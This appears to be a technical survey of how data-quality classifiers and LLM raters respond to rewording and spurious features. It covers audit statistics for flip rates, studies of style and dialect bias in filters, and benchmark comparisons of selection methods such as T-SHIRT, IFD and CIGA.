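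$$\frac{100\times0.6}{100\times0.6+900\times0.9}\approx6.9\%$$

instead of the 10% that the developer would report without a check.

Perplexity measurements and classifiers give essentially the same score each time they are run on the same text. An LLM rater may give different scores, so an audit of one needs repeated scores of the unedited text as a control. The control is especially important when the audit averages absolute changes, because random differences can't cancel out. If repeated scores for an unchanged text are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, two of them will differ by about 0.56 on average, and a developer without a control could mistake that difference for the effect of an edit.

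In a sample report in Schwöbel and colleagues' paper, one model answered 2% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, ignoring articles and punctuation, yet the average absolute change in its accuracy after adding typos and similar errors was 4.6 percentage points. Losing every correct answer would account for only 2 of those points, so at least 2.6 must come from questions that the model got right only after the edits. Typos are unlikely to make questions easier, so random variation in the model's answers probably explains some of the change. In a separate test, the model's accuracy on unedited questions from the same dataset was 4%. Schwöbel and colleagues don't describe a control that repeats the original questions.

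The control should also provide a new starting score. If a rater's scores vary randomly and a developer picks texts that scored near the cutoff, some will have scored there by chance, and their next scores will tend to move away from the cutoff even without an edit.

The last step is to report flip rates with intervals. Suppose 72 of 400 texts flip after a paraphrase (18%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 22%), and 32 flip when the rater scores the original again (8%, with an interval of about 5% to 11%). Paraphrasing therefore adds about 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15 if we treat the two rates as independent. Because both rates come from the same texts, a paired calculation would usually give a narrower interval.

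Several edits of one text don't count as separate texts in this calculation, because a text that flips after one paraphrase is more likely to flip after another. With $m$ edits per text and a correlation of $r$ between their results, the number of independent observations is roughly

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 400 texts with five edits each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 results are worth about 667 independent ones.

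Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. If six of 100 texts flip, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's sample of 100,000 pages, the sampling error is only about 0.15 percentage points around a rate of 6%, so the main uncertainty is how many rewrites changed more than the style.

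## When a feature that raises a score is spurious

A spurious feature raises a text's quality score without making the text better by the standard the score is supposed to measure. Many surface features aren't spurious. Correct spelling, for example, makes a text better under a rubric that rewards readability. Content can also be spurious. A score meant to measure how well people write shouldn't depend on whether they write about advertising or travel.

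### Why the purpose of a score matters

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in its input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. To make this precise, let $Z$ be the property that shouldn't matter, such as style, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if its style had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A score $f$ is counterfactually invariant to style if

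$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of styles $z$ and $z'$. Nobody can observe both versions of a page, because its author wrote only one. Rewriting the page gives an approximation of the missing version, as long as the rewriter leaves everything else alone. The definition also requires exact equality, so a score that moves by a hundredth of a point fails it.

Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which properties belong in $Z$, but they distinguish two ways a property can be linked to an outcome. Their example is a program that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Enthusiasm can contribute to the votes, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps more readers. But enthusiasm and votes can also have a common cause. If books get more enthusiastic reviews than clothes, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often,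 enthusiastic reviews will have more votes even if the enthusiasm helps nobody.

Formal style may be linked to good web pages because it makes explanations easier to follow, or just because careful authors, who also check their facts, tend to write formally. If only the second is true, rewriting a careless page in a formal style won't improve it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, are stricter. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the right answer. With two possible answers, this means $p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic or negated. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word helps if the goal is only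 to classify reviews accurately, but they consider it a fault if the goal is a machine that understands how people express opinions.

Their condition is too strict for most quality scores. A page that contains "photosynthesis" is more likely to cover a school subject, so a score for educational value should respond to the word. A filter can even benefit from a feature that adds nothing to quality, if it usually appears on good pages. But this association may not last. If website owners start polishing careless pages with LLMs, a formal style will no longer identify careful authors. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best predictor among those that ignore such a feature remains the best of them when the association changes.

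### From one changed score to a biased filter

It is tempting to conclude from a single reworded text that a filter selects for style. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The edit left the text's quality the same.
2. The score changed.
3. The score therefore responds to something other than quality.
4. The original text scored high because of this other thing.
5. A filter that uses the score therefore selects for it.

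An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its quality, since several rubrics reward form. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of filtering web text and found that human judgements had only limited value for identifying good training data, so a model might learn more from one of two versions that people consider equally good. The edit also might not have caused the change in score, because an LLM rater can give the same text different grades.

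If an edit changes the score but not the quality, the score must depend on something other than quality. But this doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. In the "average" example, the right score could be either one or something in between.

The score may also respond to wording in no consistent direction. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of formal and chatty pages, 10% of each should pass the cutoff, and 15% of each score within any one-point range near it. Wording leads one classifier to add 0.3 points to half the pages in each style and subtract 0.3 from the other half. In both styles, about 2.25% of pages wrongly enter the dataset and 2.25% wrongly drop out, so the dataset remains half formal. Another classifier adds 0.3 to every formal page and subtracts 0.3 from every chatty one. It keeps 14.5% of the formal pages and 5.5% of the chatty ones, so nearly three quarters of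 its dataset is formal. In both cases the flip rate is 4.5% and the average absolute change is 0.3. Random sensitivity still removes some good pages, but it doesn't favor either style.

An edit can also lower a score because the classifier penalizes the replacement, rather than because it favored the original wording. Trying several synonyms helps distinguish the two. If every synonym lowers the score, the classifier probably favored the original word, but if only one does, the classifier probably penalizes that synonym. Even a favored word doesn't affect the decision if the page would pass the cutoff without it.

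One example also can't show how common the problem is. The study of Wikipedia-style rewriting gives a rate, but only for pages that would enter the dataset if rewritten. To conclude that a filter selects for style, we need to know how many of the pages it already keeps would be dropped if their style changed. A researcher could rewrite a sample of those pages in a chatty style and count how many drop out. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report such a test.

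A score can also be stable under rewording and still reward a spurious feature. Synonym swaps leave a page's headings, layout and length almost unchanged, so they can't reveal whether the score depends on those features. A score that only counted words would barely change, and researchers have tried selecting texts by length alone. Similarly, if an LLM writes five paraphrases in the same polished style, their scores may agree because the polish raises all five equally.

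### How a classifier learns the wording of its reference set

A classifier that separates a trusted reference set from ordinary web text learns whatever distinguishes the two, including wording. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a classifier's score represents. If the classifier is ideal and its training set has equal numbers of texts from each source, the score of a text $x$ is

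$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under the two sources. The score rises with the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{web}}(x)$, so ranking texts by score is the same as ranking them by this ratio. A text that is typical of the reference set doesn't score high if it is equally typical of the web.

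A simple classifier can estimate the ratio from word counts. If it treats the words in a text as independent, each word contributes separately to the log-odds of the score:

$$\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=\sum_w n_w\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}{p_{\text{web}}(w)}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "approximately" appears 40 times per million words in the reference set and 10 times per million in web text, while "about" is equally common in both. Each "approximately" then adds $\log 4$, or 1.39, to the log-odds, and "about" adds nothing. A short text that contains one "approximately" and scores 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41. Replacing the word with "about" lowers the log-odds to −0.98 and the score to 0.27. With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer would discard the text, although its meaning hasn't changed.

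In this formula, a word has the same effect on the log-odds however long the text is. Many classifiers instead average over the words or turn the whole page into a single embedding, so one word matters less in a long text, as with perplexity. If an averaging classifier adds 1.39 to the log-odds for one "approximately" in a ten-word text, it would add only 0.07 for the same word in a 200-word page, and replacing the word would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.58. But averaging doesn't reduce the effect when the style changes throughout the page. Replacing 20 such words would again lower the score to 0.27.

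Developers use simple classifiers of this kind. The best one tested in *DataComp-LM* relied on bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) and a carefully chosen set of examples.

A classifier trained on an LLM's grades can learn to give formal wording higher scores if the pages with high grades tend to be formal, even if the LLM gave no credit for formality.

The way developers collect examples can also create a link that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose that half of all formal pages are good and half are poor, but the developer takes most of the poor examples from adverts and spam and so misses a fraction $r$ of the poor formal pages. In a simple model that Gardner and colleagues use for biased data collection, the share of good pages among the remaining formal ones is

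$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more examples in the same way won't correct the false pattern and will only make it look more certain.

The text that the classifier learns to reject matters as much as the reference set, because it determines $p_{\text{web}}$. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tried replacing random web pages with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. One of these pages was a set of well-written notices from French schools about newspaper collections and enrolment. Pages like this are fluent but have little lasting use. When fluent text is common in both the reference set and the rejected text, the likelihood ratio for fluency moves closer to 1, and fluency should add less to the score.

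Nait Saada and colleagues found evidence that these filters select for what distinguishes the reference set, which may be only part of what the set contains. They divided a reference set into ten groups by classifier score and trained models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter selection made the models better at predicting the top-scoring reference texts and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring ones.

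Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's scores behave like a measure of quality. For comparison, they made web text worse by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on less shuffled data usually predicted the more heavily shuffled data better than models trained on the more heavily shuffled data itself. Data selected by classifier score showed no such pattern, so they conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. Their test can't separate style from subject, though, and similarity of subject needn't be spurious.

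### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt an early filter of this type, which OpenAI had described for GPT-3 in 2020. The filter is a word-based classifier that separates books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

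In Gururangan and colleagues' sample of 10,000 opinion articles, articles twice as long scored about 9 percentage points higher, after adjusting for topic and pronouns. Articles that used first- or second-person pronouns such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Topic mattered more. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. These results don't show that length is spurious, because a longer article may contain more information. The study adjusted for only ten broad topics, so articles on the same topic could still differ a lot in content.

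Articles from larger schools in urban, wealthier and more educated areas scored higher. Each factor's own effect was small. With the other factors equal, schools in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on average than schools in an entirely urban one, and a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of 1 point. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

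It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from wording. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for topic, and rural students may write about different things. Schools with more money may also produce better newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues didn't score the same article in two dialects, which would be needed to test for a dialect penalty. The likelihood ratio does give a reason to expect such a penalty. If a dialect's words and constructions are rarer in books, Wikipedia and popular news than on the web as a whole, they will lower the score whatever the writer uses them to express. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that a cruder filter, which drops pages containing words from a banned list, removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

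They then compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. Scores did not differ significantly between articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and articles from outlets rated as unreliable. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower even than amateur fiction.

For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether adverts exaggerate how good products are scored about 67 points higher than essays on the comparison question, after adjusting for the examiners' scores. If the filter is supposed to measure writing skill, the choice of question is clearly spurious. But a training-data filter doesn't have to agree with English examiners, and a developer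 may have reasons to want more text about advertising than about travel.

### Pages on which French classifiers disagree

More recently, Turki and colleagues scored the same French web pages with several classifiers. The baseline was trained only on French examples. The others were trained on a large pool of languages, Nordic languages, or Romance languages other than French. The table shows five of the pages whose rank changed most.

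| Page | French-only score | Other score | Languages of the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent-looking French with no meaning | 0.996 | 0.020 | Large pool |
| Essay on poetry with labelled sections | 0.130 | 0.999 | Large pool |
| Online shop page with an empty cart | 0.671 | 0.000 | Nordic |
| Park page with opening hours and local history | 0.000 | 0.353 | Nordic |
| A psalm | 0.000 | 0.994 | Romance without French |

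The shop page is an example of boilerplate, the standard text that a website repeats on many pages. It consists largely of a brand index and an out-of-stock notice. Turki and colleagues suggest that the French-only classifier scored it highly for its fluent writing, but the page has hardly any writing. About a tenth of French pages scored above 0.045 on this classifier, so a developer who kept the top tenth would have included both the shop page and the meaningless text.

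It can be hard to tell whether a feature is spurious. The poetry essay, for example, labels its parts "Introduction", "Thesis", "Antithesis" and "Conclusion", and Turki and colleagues think the multilingual classifier recognized these as signs of academic writing. The labels may help a reader follow the argument, or they may raise the score of any text that contains them. Removing the labels and scoring the essay again would show how much they contribute, but the paper doesn't report this test. All five pages are extreme cases, so we can't tell from them how often such features affect a score.

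A separate test is more informative because Turki and colleagues didn't choose its texts based on their scores. They had an LLM write 10,000 grammatical but meaningless texts, matched them in length to web pages, and checked how many would pass a filter that keeps the top tenth. In French, fewer of these texts passed with the multilingual classifier than with the French-only one. The advantage was much smaller in Spanish and absent in Chinese. Training on more languages therefore doesn't reliably stop a classifier from scoring text highly just because it is fluent.

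Agreement between classifiers doesn't rule out a spurious feature either. A classifier trained on four Nordic languages ranked French pages much as the French-only classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Both could be relying on headings and lists, which look much the same in French and Swedish. Turki and colleagues partly take the agreement as evidence that the Nordic classifier can't depend on surface patterns, because the languages have so little in common. But they acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned shared features such as Wikipedia's formatting or the templates of instruction data.

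### Tests beyond rewording

For a classifier based on word counts, a developer can inspect the weight of each word. This doesn't work for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, because its weights apply to the numbers in an embedding, which have no obvious meaning. The developer can instead score single words. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared words that were strongly linked to an answer in the dataset with words that weren't. On the larger of two datasets, the linked words raised the model's probability for that answer by 8 to 15 percentage points. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the same words may have less influence in a full text.

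A developer can also look for suspicious words in the graded pages before training a classifier. Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word appears, $\hat p$ is the share of those cases with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carries no information. In the held-out pages for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, about 9.3% had a grade of 3 or more. If a word appeared on 4,000 pages and 12% of them had such a grade, $z$ would be about 6. With 400 pages and the same 12%, it would be only 1.9. A developer who checks 28,000 words, as Gardner and colleagues did for one dataset, should ignore values below about 5 to avoid false alarms. A high value shows only that the word and the grade go together, which is what we should expect for "photosynthesis".

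*Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) tests whether a model uses a feature by comparing the model's accuracy on items with and without that feature. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a simple word-based model was 30 percentage points more accurate when the word "sleeping" appeared, while the larger model RoBERTa was about 5 points more accurate. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the word, because the items containing it may just be easier. For a quality classifier, checking the direction of the errors would be more useful, for example whether the classifier overrates pages with headings more often than pages without them.

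Veitch and colleagues derive another test, which doesn't require rewriting pages. If a score ignores style, and style is linked to quality only through a common cause, formal and chatty pages should have the same distribution of scores. If the link instead comes from how pages entered the collection, and style itself adds nothing to quality, the distributions should match among pages of equal quality. A score that passes the test may still depend on style. For web pages, a failure is weak evidence of such dependence unless the developer compares pages on the same subject, because science pages, for example, are often more formal than recipes.

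A developer can test for an effect of length by comparing pages of similar length or adjusting for length statistically. Cutting every page to the same number of words is simpler, but it also removes content. The developer can also add a second copy of a page's text to the end of the page. The copy adds no information, so if the score rises, the classifier is probably rewarding length. This test works only if the classifier reads far enough to reach the second copy.

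The most direct complement to rewording is to change the content and keep the style, as Turki and colleagues did with their meaningless texts. A developer can combine the two tests by writing each page in two styles, with a sound version and a nonsense version in each style. The scores below are invented.

| Content | Chatty style | Encyclopedic style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Nonsense | 0.4 | 2.6 |

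The encyclopedic style adds only 0.4 points to the scores of sound pages, which a developer might tolerate, but it adds 2.2 points to the score of nonsense and takes it close to the cutoff. A test limited to rewordings of sound pages would miss the larger effect.

A developer who finds such a problem might add edited pages to the classifier's training data, but the edits can introduce patterns of their own. Gardner and colleagues recommend that about half of the edits change the correct label. They compared two datasets that people had edited, one of yes-or-no questions and one of film reviews. In the questions, for the median word, 43% of edits changed the label, and most of the links between single words and answers disappeared. In the reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the links between single words and labels stayed about as strong as before.

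## Whether choosing stably scored examples trains better models

A developer can also keep an unstable score and avoid the examples on which it is unstable. T-SHIRT, the method from Fu and colleagues that adds noise to token embeddings, does this for instruction tuning. Its benchmark tests are the main evidence on whether models learn more from stably scored examples. Models trained on its selections did slightly better on average than models trained on the examples with the highest IFD, but the stability rule accounts for only part of that gain.

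### The two-stage rule

T-SHIRT selects examples by the mean and variance of their Selective IFD scores under noise. To choose $b$ examples, it first takes the $\gamma b$ examples with the highest means, then keeps the $b$ of those with the lowest variances. Fu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2, so the second stage discards half of the candidates. The invented scores below show the result for a budget of two examples.

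| Example | Mean score | Variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.0009 | Dropped at the second stage |
| B | 0.97 | 0.0001 | Kept |
| C | 0.96 | 0.0006 | Dropped at the second stage |
| D | 0.95 | 0.0002 | Kept |
| E | 0.90 | 0.00001 | Dropped at the first stage |

Example E has the most stable score but never reaches the second stage, while A has the highest mean but is still not selected. A larger $\gamma$ would give stability more weight, and with $\gamma=1$ the variance would have no effect. Fu and colleagues don't report results for other values of $\gamma$.

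### Benchmark results

In the main test, Fu and colleagues used each method to select 5% (about 2,600) of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca-GPT-4, and trained two base models on each selection. They averaged the results of eight benchmarks. Six have fixed answers: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For the other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge compares the model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4.

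GSM8K results varied far more than the others, so the table also gives the average of the other seven benchmarks, calculated from the published results. Here $k$ is the percentage of response tokens that Selective IFD keeps.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, all eight | Llama-3.1-8B, without GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, all eight | Qwen-2.5-7B, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.23 | 43.59 | 52.50 | 48.99 |
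| Random 5% | 42.99 | 44.75 | 49.70 | 52.07 |
| IFD | 46.94 | 46.26 | 56.81 | 52.57 |
| T-SHIRT, $k=50$ | 47.34 | 46.81 | 57.60 | 53.42 |
| T-SHIRT, $k=75$ | 47.71 | 46.85 | 57.52 | 53.28 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise T-SHIRT's gain over training on the full dataset, which was 5.48 points on Llama and 5.10 on Qwen. But ordinary IFD already gains 4.71 and 4.31 points, so T-SHIRT adds less than 0.8 on either model. Training on less data also seems to help in itself. With GSM8K excluded, training on a random 5% of the data beat training on all of it by 1.2 points on Llama and 3.1 on Qwen. Every model made three passes through its data, so those trained on 5% had about a twentieth of the updates and may have kept more of what they learned in pretraining.

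On Qwen, GSM8K accounts for 6.7 of the 7.9 points by which T-SHIRT with $k=50$ beats random selection on average. The model trained on random examples scored 33.13 on GSM8K, against 86.81 for T-SHIRT. When Fu and colleagues repeated the random selection with three seeds, the GSM8K scores averaged 50.5 with a standard deviation of 14.2, while no other fixed-answer benchmark had a standard deviation above 0.31. The variation in GSM8K scores is therefore unlikely to reflect general ability. An answer must match the reference exactly to count as correct on GSM8K, so a model that solves a problem but writes the result in an unexpected form may score nothing.

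GSM8K has less effect on the comparison with IFD. It accounts for about a third of T-SHIRT's lead on Llama and almost none on Qwen, where nearly half of the lead comes from AlpacaEval. But on Llama, both versions of T-SHIRT did worse than IFD on Arena-Hard.

A second test used Magpie, a dataset of 300,000 LLM-generated examples that had already passed several filters. Trained on 10,000 selected examples, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 58.45 with T-SHIRT and 58.05 with IFD. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the averages were 63.79 and 63.12, and about two thirds of that lead came from the two benchmarks that use an LLM judge. T-SHIRT therefore beat IFD in all four combinations of model and dataset, which is harder to attribute to chance than any single result, but each lead was less than one point. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues list model size among their limitations.

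### How much of the gain comes from stability

T-SHIRT changes IFD selection by replacing IFD with Selective IFD and adding the two-stage neighbourhood rule. Fu and colleagues tested each change separately on Alpaca-GPT-4, using only the six benchmarks with fixed answers.

| Score | Neighbourhood rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | No | 60.01 | 70.48 |
| IFD | Yes | 60.84 | 70.78 |
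| Selective IFD | No | 60.66 | 70.78 |
| Selective IFD | Yes | 60.91 | 70.91 |

Adding the neighbourhood rule to ordinary IFD raised the average by 0.83 points on Llama and 0.30 on Qwen, but adding it to Selective IFD gave only 0.25 and 0.13. A developer who already uses Selective IFD therefore gains little from adding the rule.

Fu and colleagues call these improvements significant but report no statistical test. They give standard deviations only for random selection and for T-SHIRT with $k=50$, both on Qwen-2.5-7B. T-SHIRT's average over the six benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.07 across three seeds. That is probably a little low, since the deviations of the six separate benchmarks would imply about 0.11 if they were independent. With a standard deviation of 0.11 for each run, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of

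$$\sqrt{2}\times0.11\approx0.16$$

The gain of 0.13 on Qwen is smaller than this, so it could easily be chance. The gain of 0.30 is nearly twice this and more likely to be real. There are no repeated runs for Llama, where the largest gain appeared, or for IFD on either model.

The neighbourhood rule combines three changes. It ranks examples by the mean of their noisy scores instead of the original score, then prefers those with low variance. It also selects from further down the ranking, because the final 5% comes from the top 10%. This last change could help even if stability were irrelevant, because the highest IFD scores are close to the cutoff at 1, and the very top of the ranking may therefore contain more mismatched pairs than the next 5%. Choosing a random half of the top 10% would separate this effect from the effect of variance, but Fu and colleagues don't report that test.

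They reversed the second stage, keeping the candidates with high variance. The average fell by 2.29 points on Llama (from 60.91 to 58.62) and by 4.86 points on Qwen (from 70.91 to 66.05). These differences are much larger than any in the table above and are the best evidence that variance under noise is related to an example's value.

A developer stands to gain much less than the size of this loss suggests, though. With $\gamma=2$, the low-variance and high-variance selections are the two halves of the same candidates. A developer would otherwise use ordinary selection by Selective IFD, which scored 60.66 on Llama and 70.78 on Qwen. Compared with that, choosing the unstable half lowered the score by 2.04 points on Llama and 4.73 on Qwen, while choosing the stable half raised it by only 0.25 and 0.13. Training only on unstable examples seems to be harmful, but ordinary selection apparently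 either includes few of them or includes them without much harm.

GSM8K may also explain much of the loss. Fu and colleagues don't break this result down by benchmark, but a fall of about 29 points on GSM8K alone would lower a six-benchmark average by 4.86 points. A fall that large is plausible, because the same model scored 54 points lower on GSM8K with random selection than with T-SHIRT. If so, the model may mainly have learned from the unstable examples to write its answers in the wrong form.

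The number of noisy copies had little effect on the results. Llama did best with 10 copies and Qwen with 20, although 30 copies give a better estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 47% of the variance with 10 copies and 26% with 30. If ranking examples accurately by variance were important, the poorer estimates should have led to worse models. The differences were small enough to be noise, so the test can't rule out a weak effect.

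### What low variance might stand for

Fu and colleagues don't test whether the examples they selected have more stable scores after real synonym swaps. Low variance under noise could indicate some other useful property, such as response length, since T-SHIRT's noise affects long responses less.

Each token in a longer example receives less noise, and averaging over a longer response cancels more of the random changes in separate tokens. For an instruction of $L$ tokens and a response of $T$ tokens, suppose that the noise changes each $D_t$ (the gain in log-probability from seeing the instruction) independently, and that the variance of each change is proportional to the squared noise per token. For scores close to 1, the variance is then approximately

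$$\sigma^2\propto\frac{1}{T(L+T)}$$

With a 20-token instruction, a response of 80 tokens would have 19 times the variance of a response of 380 tokens. If all the $D_t$ values moved together instead, averaging wouldn't reduce the variance, but the shorter response would still have four times the variance because each token receives more noise. A rule that selects examples with low variance should therefore tend to select long responses, even if their wording is no more robust.

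Response length could explain the gain, because simply choosing the longest responses came within 0.9 points of T-SHIRT on both models in the main test. Fu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the responses that T-SHIRT selected. To rule out length as the cause, a fairer test would sort the candidates into groups of similar length, keep the low-variance half of each group, and check whether the gain remained.

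Testing stability directly would require rewording a sample of the examples T-SHIRT selected and a sample of those it dropped at the second stage. If variance under noise predicts sensitivity to wording, the selected examples should fall out of the top 10% less often than the dropped ones after rewording. Rewording only a few hundred examples would avoid most of the cost that led Fu and colleagues to use noise instead.

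### Comparisons since T-SHIRT

No independent replication of T-SHIRT appears to have been published by October 2026. Fu and colleagues have released their code, and repeating the selection step would take little compute.

A later comparison gives some reason to doubt how well IFD's advantage carries over to other tests. In *RICO*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15% of the original Alpaca dataset, chosen by various methods. They didn't test T-SHIRT, but they did test Superfiltering, which computes IFD with GPT-2. The model trained on Superfiltering's selection averaged 41.02 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 40.52 for random selection. In Fu and colleagues' main test, IFD beat random selection by almost four points on the same base model. Part of the difference is probably due to GSM8K, which *RICO*'s benchmarks don't include. Without it, IFD's lead in Fu and colleagues'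 results falls to 1.5 points. The two studies also used different datasets and kept different shares of the examples.

Yang and colleagues' own method removes one surface feature from the score directly. It places a candidate training example in the prompt and measures how much this lowers the model's perplexity on the answers to 1,020 other instructions. They noticed that perplexity tends to fall when the prompt gets longer, even if the added text is uninformative. They therefore compare each candidate $T_j$ with a meaningless random text of the same length, $T_j^{\text{rand}}$. For an assessment example $S_i$, the score is

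$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T_j^{\text{rand}})-\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T_j)}{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A candidate scores well only if it helps more than meaningless text of equal length. Their selection averaged 43.37, the best result in their comparison. The method differs from IFD selection in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the length adjustment contributed.

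### Stability under real rewording

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) introduces CIGA, a method that uses real changes in wording and format instead of noise. CIGA selects training examples for a particular task, using a small set of validation examples to represent that task. Methods of this type compare how a training example would change a model's weights with how the validation examples would change them, and give high scores to training examples that push the weights in a similar direction.

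Gu and colleagues made five versions of the validation examples that differed only in wording or format, and selected the top 5% of the training data with each version. They measured the overlap between two selections $A$ and $B$ by Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two selections of equal size with Jaccard similarity $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their examples. When LLaMA-2-7B computed the scores for LESS, an established method of this type, the average similarity for HellaSwag was 22.64%. Two selections therefore shared about 37% of their examples, although only the wording of the instructions had changed.

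CIGA looks for a layer of the model whose weight changes are large but vary little with wording. For each layer $l$ it calculates

$$S_l=\hat{\mu}_l-0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_l$$

where $\hat{\mu}_l$ is the average size of the weight changes and $\hat{\sigma}_l$ is their spread across the reworded versions, both standardised across layers. It uses only the layer with the highest score, then combines the resulting ranking with one based on how similar the texts' embeddings are. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model.

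| Model that computed the scores | LESS, average similarity | CIGA, average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 48.24% | 58.33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.03% | 48.68% |

On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering task, however, CIGA was less stable than LESS with Qwen3, at 50.03% against 62.75%. These figures also measure something different from T-SHIRT's variance, because Gu and colleagues reworded the examples that define the task and left the training examples unchanged. A method could choose consistently in this test and still score a training example differently once it is reworded.

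Training on CIGA's selections gave a higher average score than any other selection method, beating random selection by 2.11 points on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.04 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Unlike Fu and colleagues, Gu and colleagues report paired statistical tests. On LLaMA-2, the gains were significant against every other selection method. On Qwen3, they were significant against random selection and two other methods, but not against LESS or IFD, even though CIGA's selections were more stable than those of LESS. Gu and colleagues cite T-SHIRT but didn't compare CIGA with it.

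Using five reworded versions instead of three to choose the layer raised the average similarity by 1.96 percentage points on LLaMA-2 and 3.09 on Qwen3, but average benchmark results changed by less than 0.4 points. Greater stability therefore didn't clearly improve downstream performance.

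## Whether filters that reward surface features still improve models

A filter that responds to style and misjudges some pages can still improve a model, as long as it raises the average usefulness of the training text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, yet the model trained on the pages it selected scored higher on MMLU and ARC than the model trained on plain FineWeb.

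### A filter that is right on average

A simple model shows how an imperfect score can help. Suppose that the score, the usefulness and the formality of the texts in a collection all vary normally. If a developer keeps the top-scoring fraction, the average usefulness of the kept texts rises by

$$\text{gain}=\rho\times i$$

standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and usefulness, and $i$ is the average score of the kept texts, in standard deviations above the mean. For the top 10%, $i$ is about 1.75. Even a weak correlation of 0.3 therefore raises average usefulness by about 0.53 standard deviations, while random selection raises it by nothing.

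The same formula applies to style. If the score has a correlation of 0.6 with formality, the kept texts are also, on average, about 1.05 standard deviations more formal than the collection, so the filter narrows the data as well as improving it.

Stricter selection increases both effects. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises $i$ to about 2.67, which increases the gain by about half but discards nine tenths of the remaining text. The formula also leaves out the harm from losing variety.

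### Benchmark gains from classifier filtering

Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured how classifier filtering affects a model by training 350-million-parameter models on filtered web text. They selected the text using five different reference sets and varied the fraction they kept. They had enough text to avoid repeating any, so the results reflect the selection rather than a shortage of data.

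Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection became stricter, except when the reference set was mathematical web pages. In that case, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

Such gains did not always come with better prediction of the reference set. The usual explanation, that the filter finds web text resembling the reference set, implies that they should have. Prediction improved consistently only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With the other four, it improved up to a point and then got worse. For two of them, the strictest selection produced models that predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

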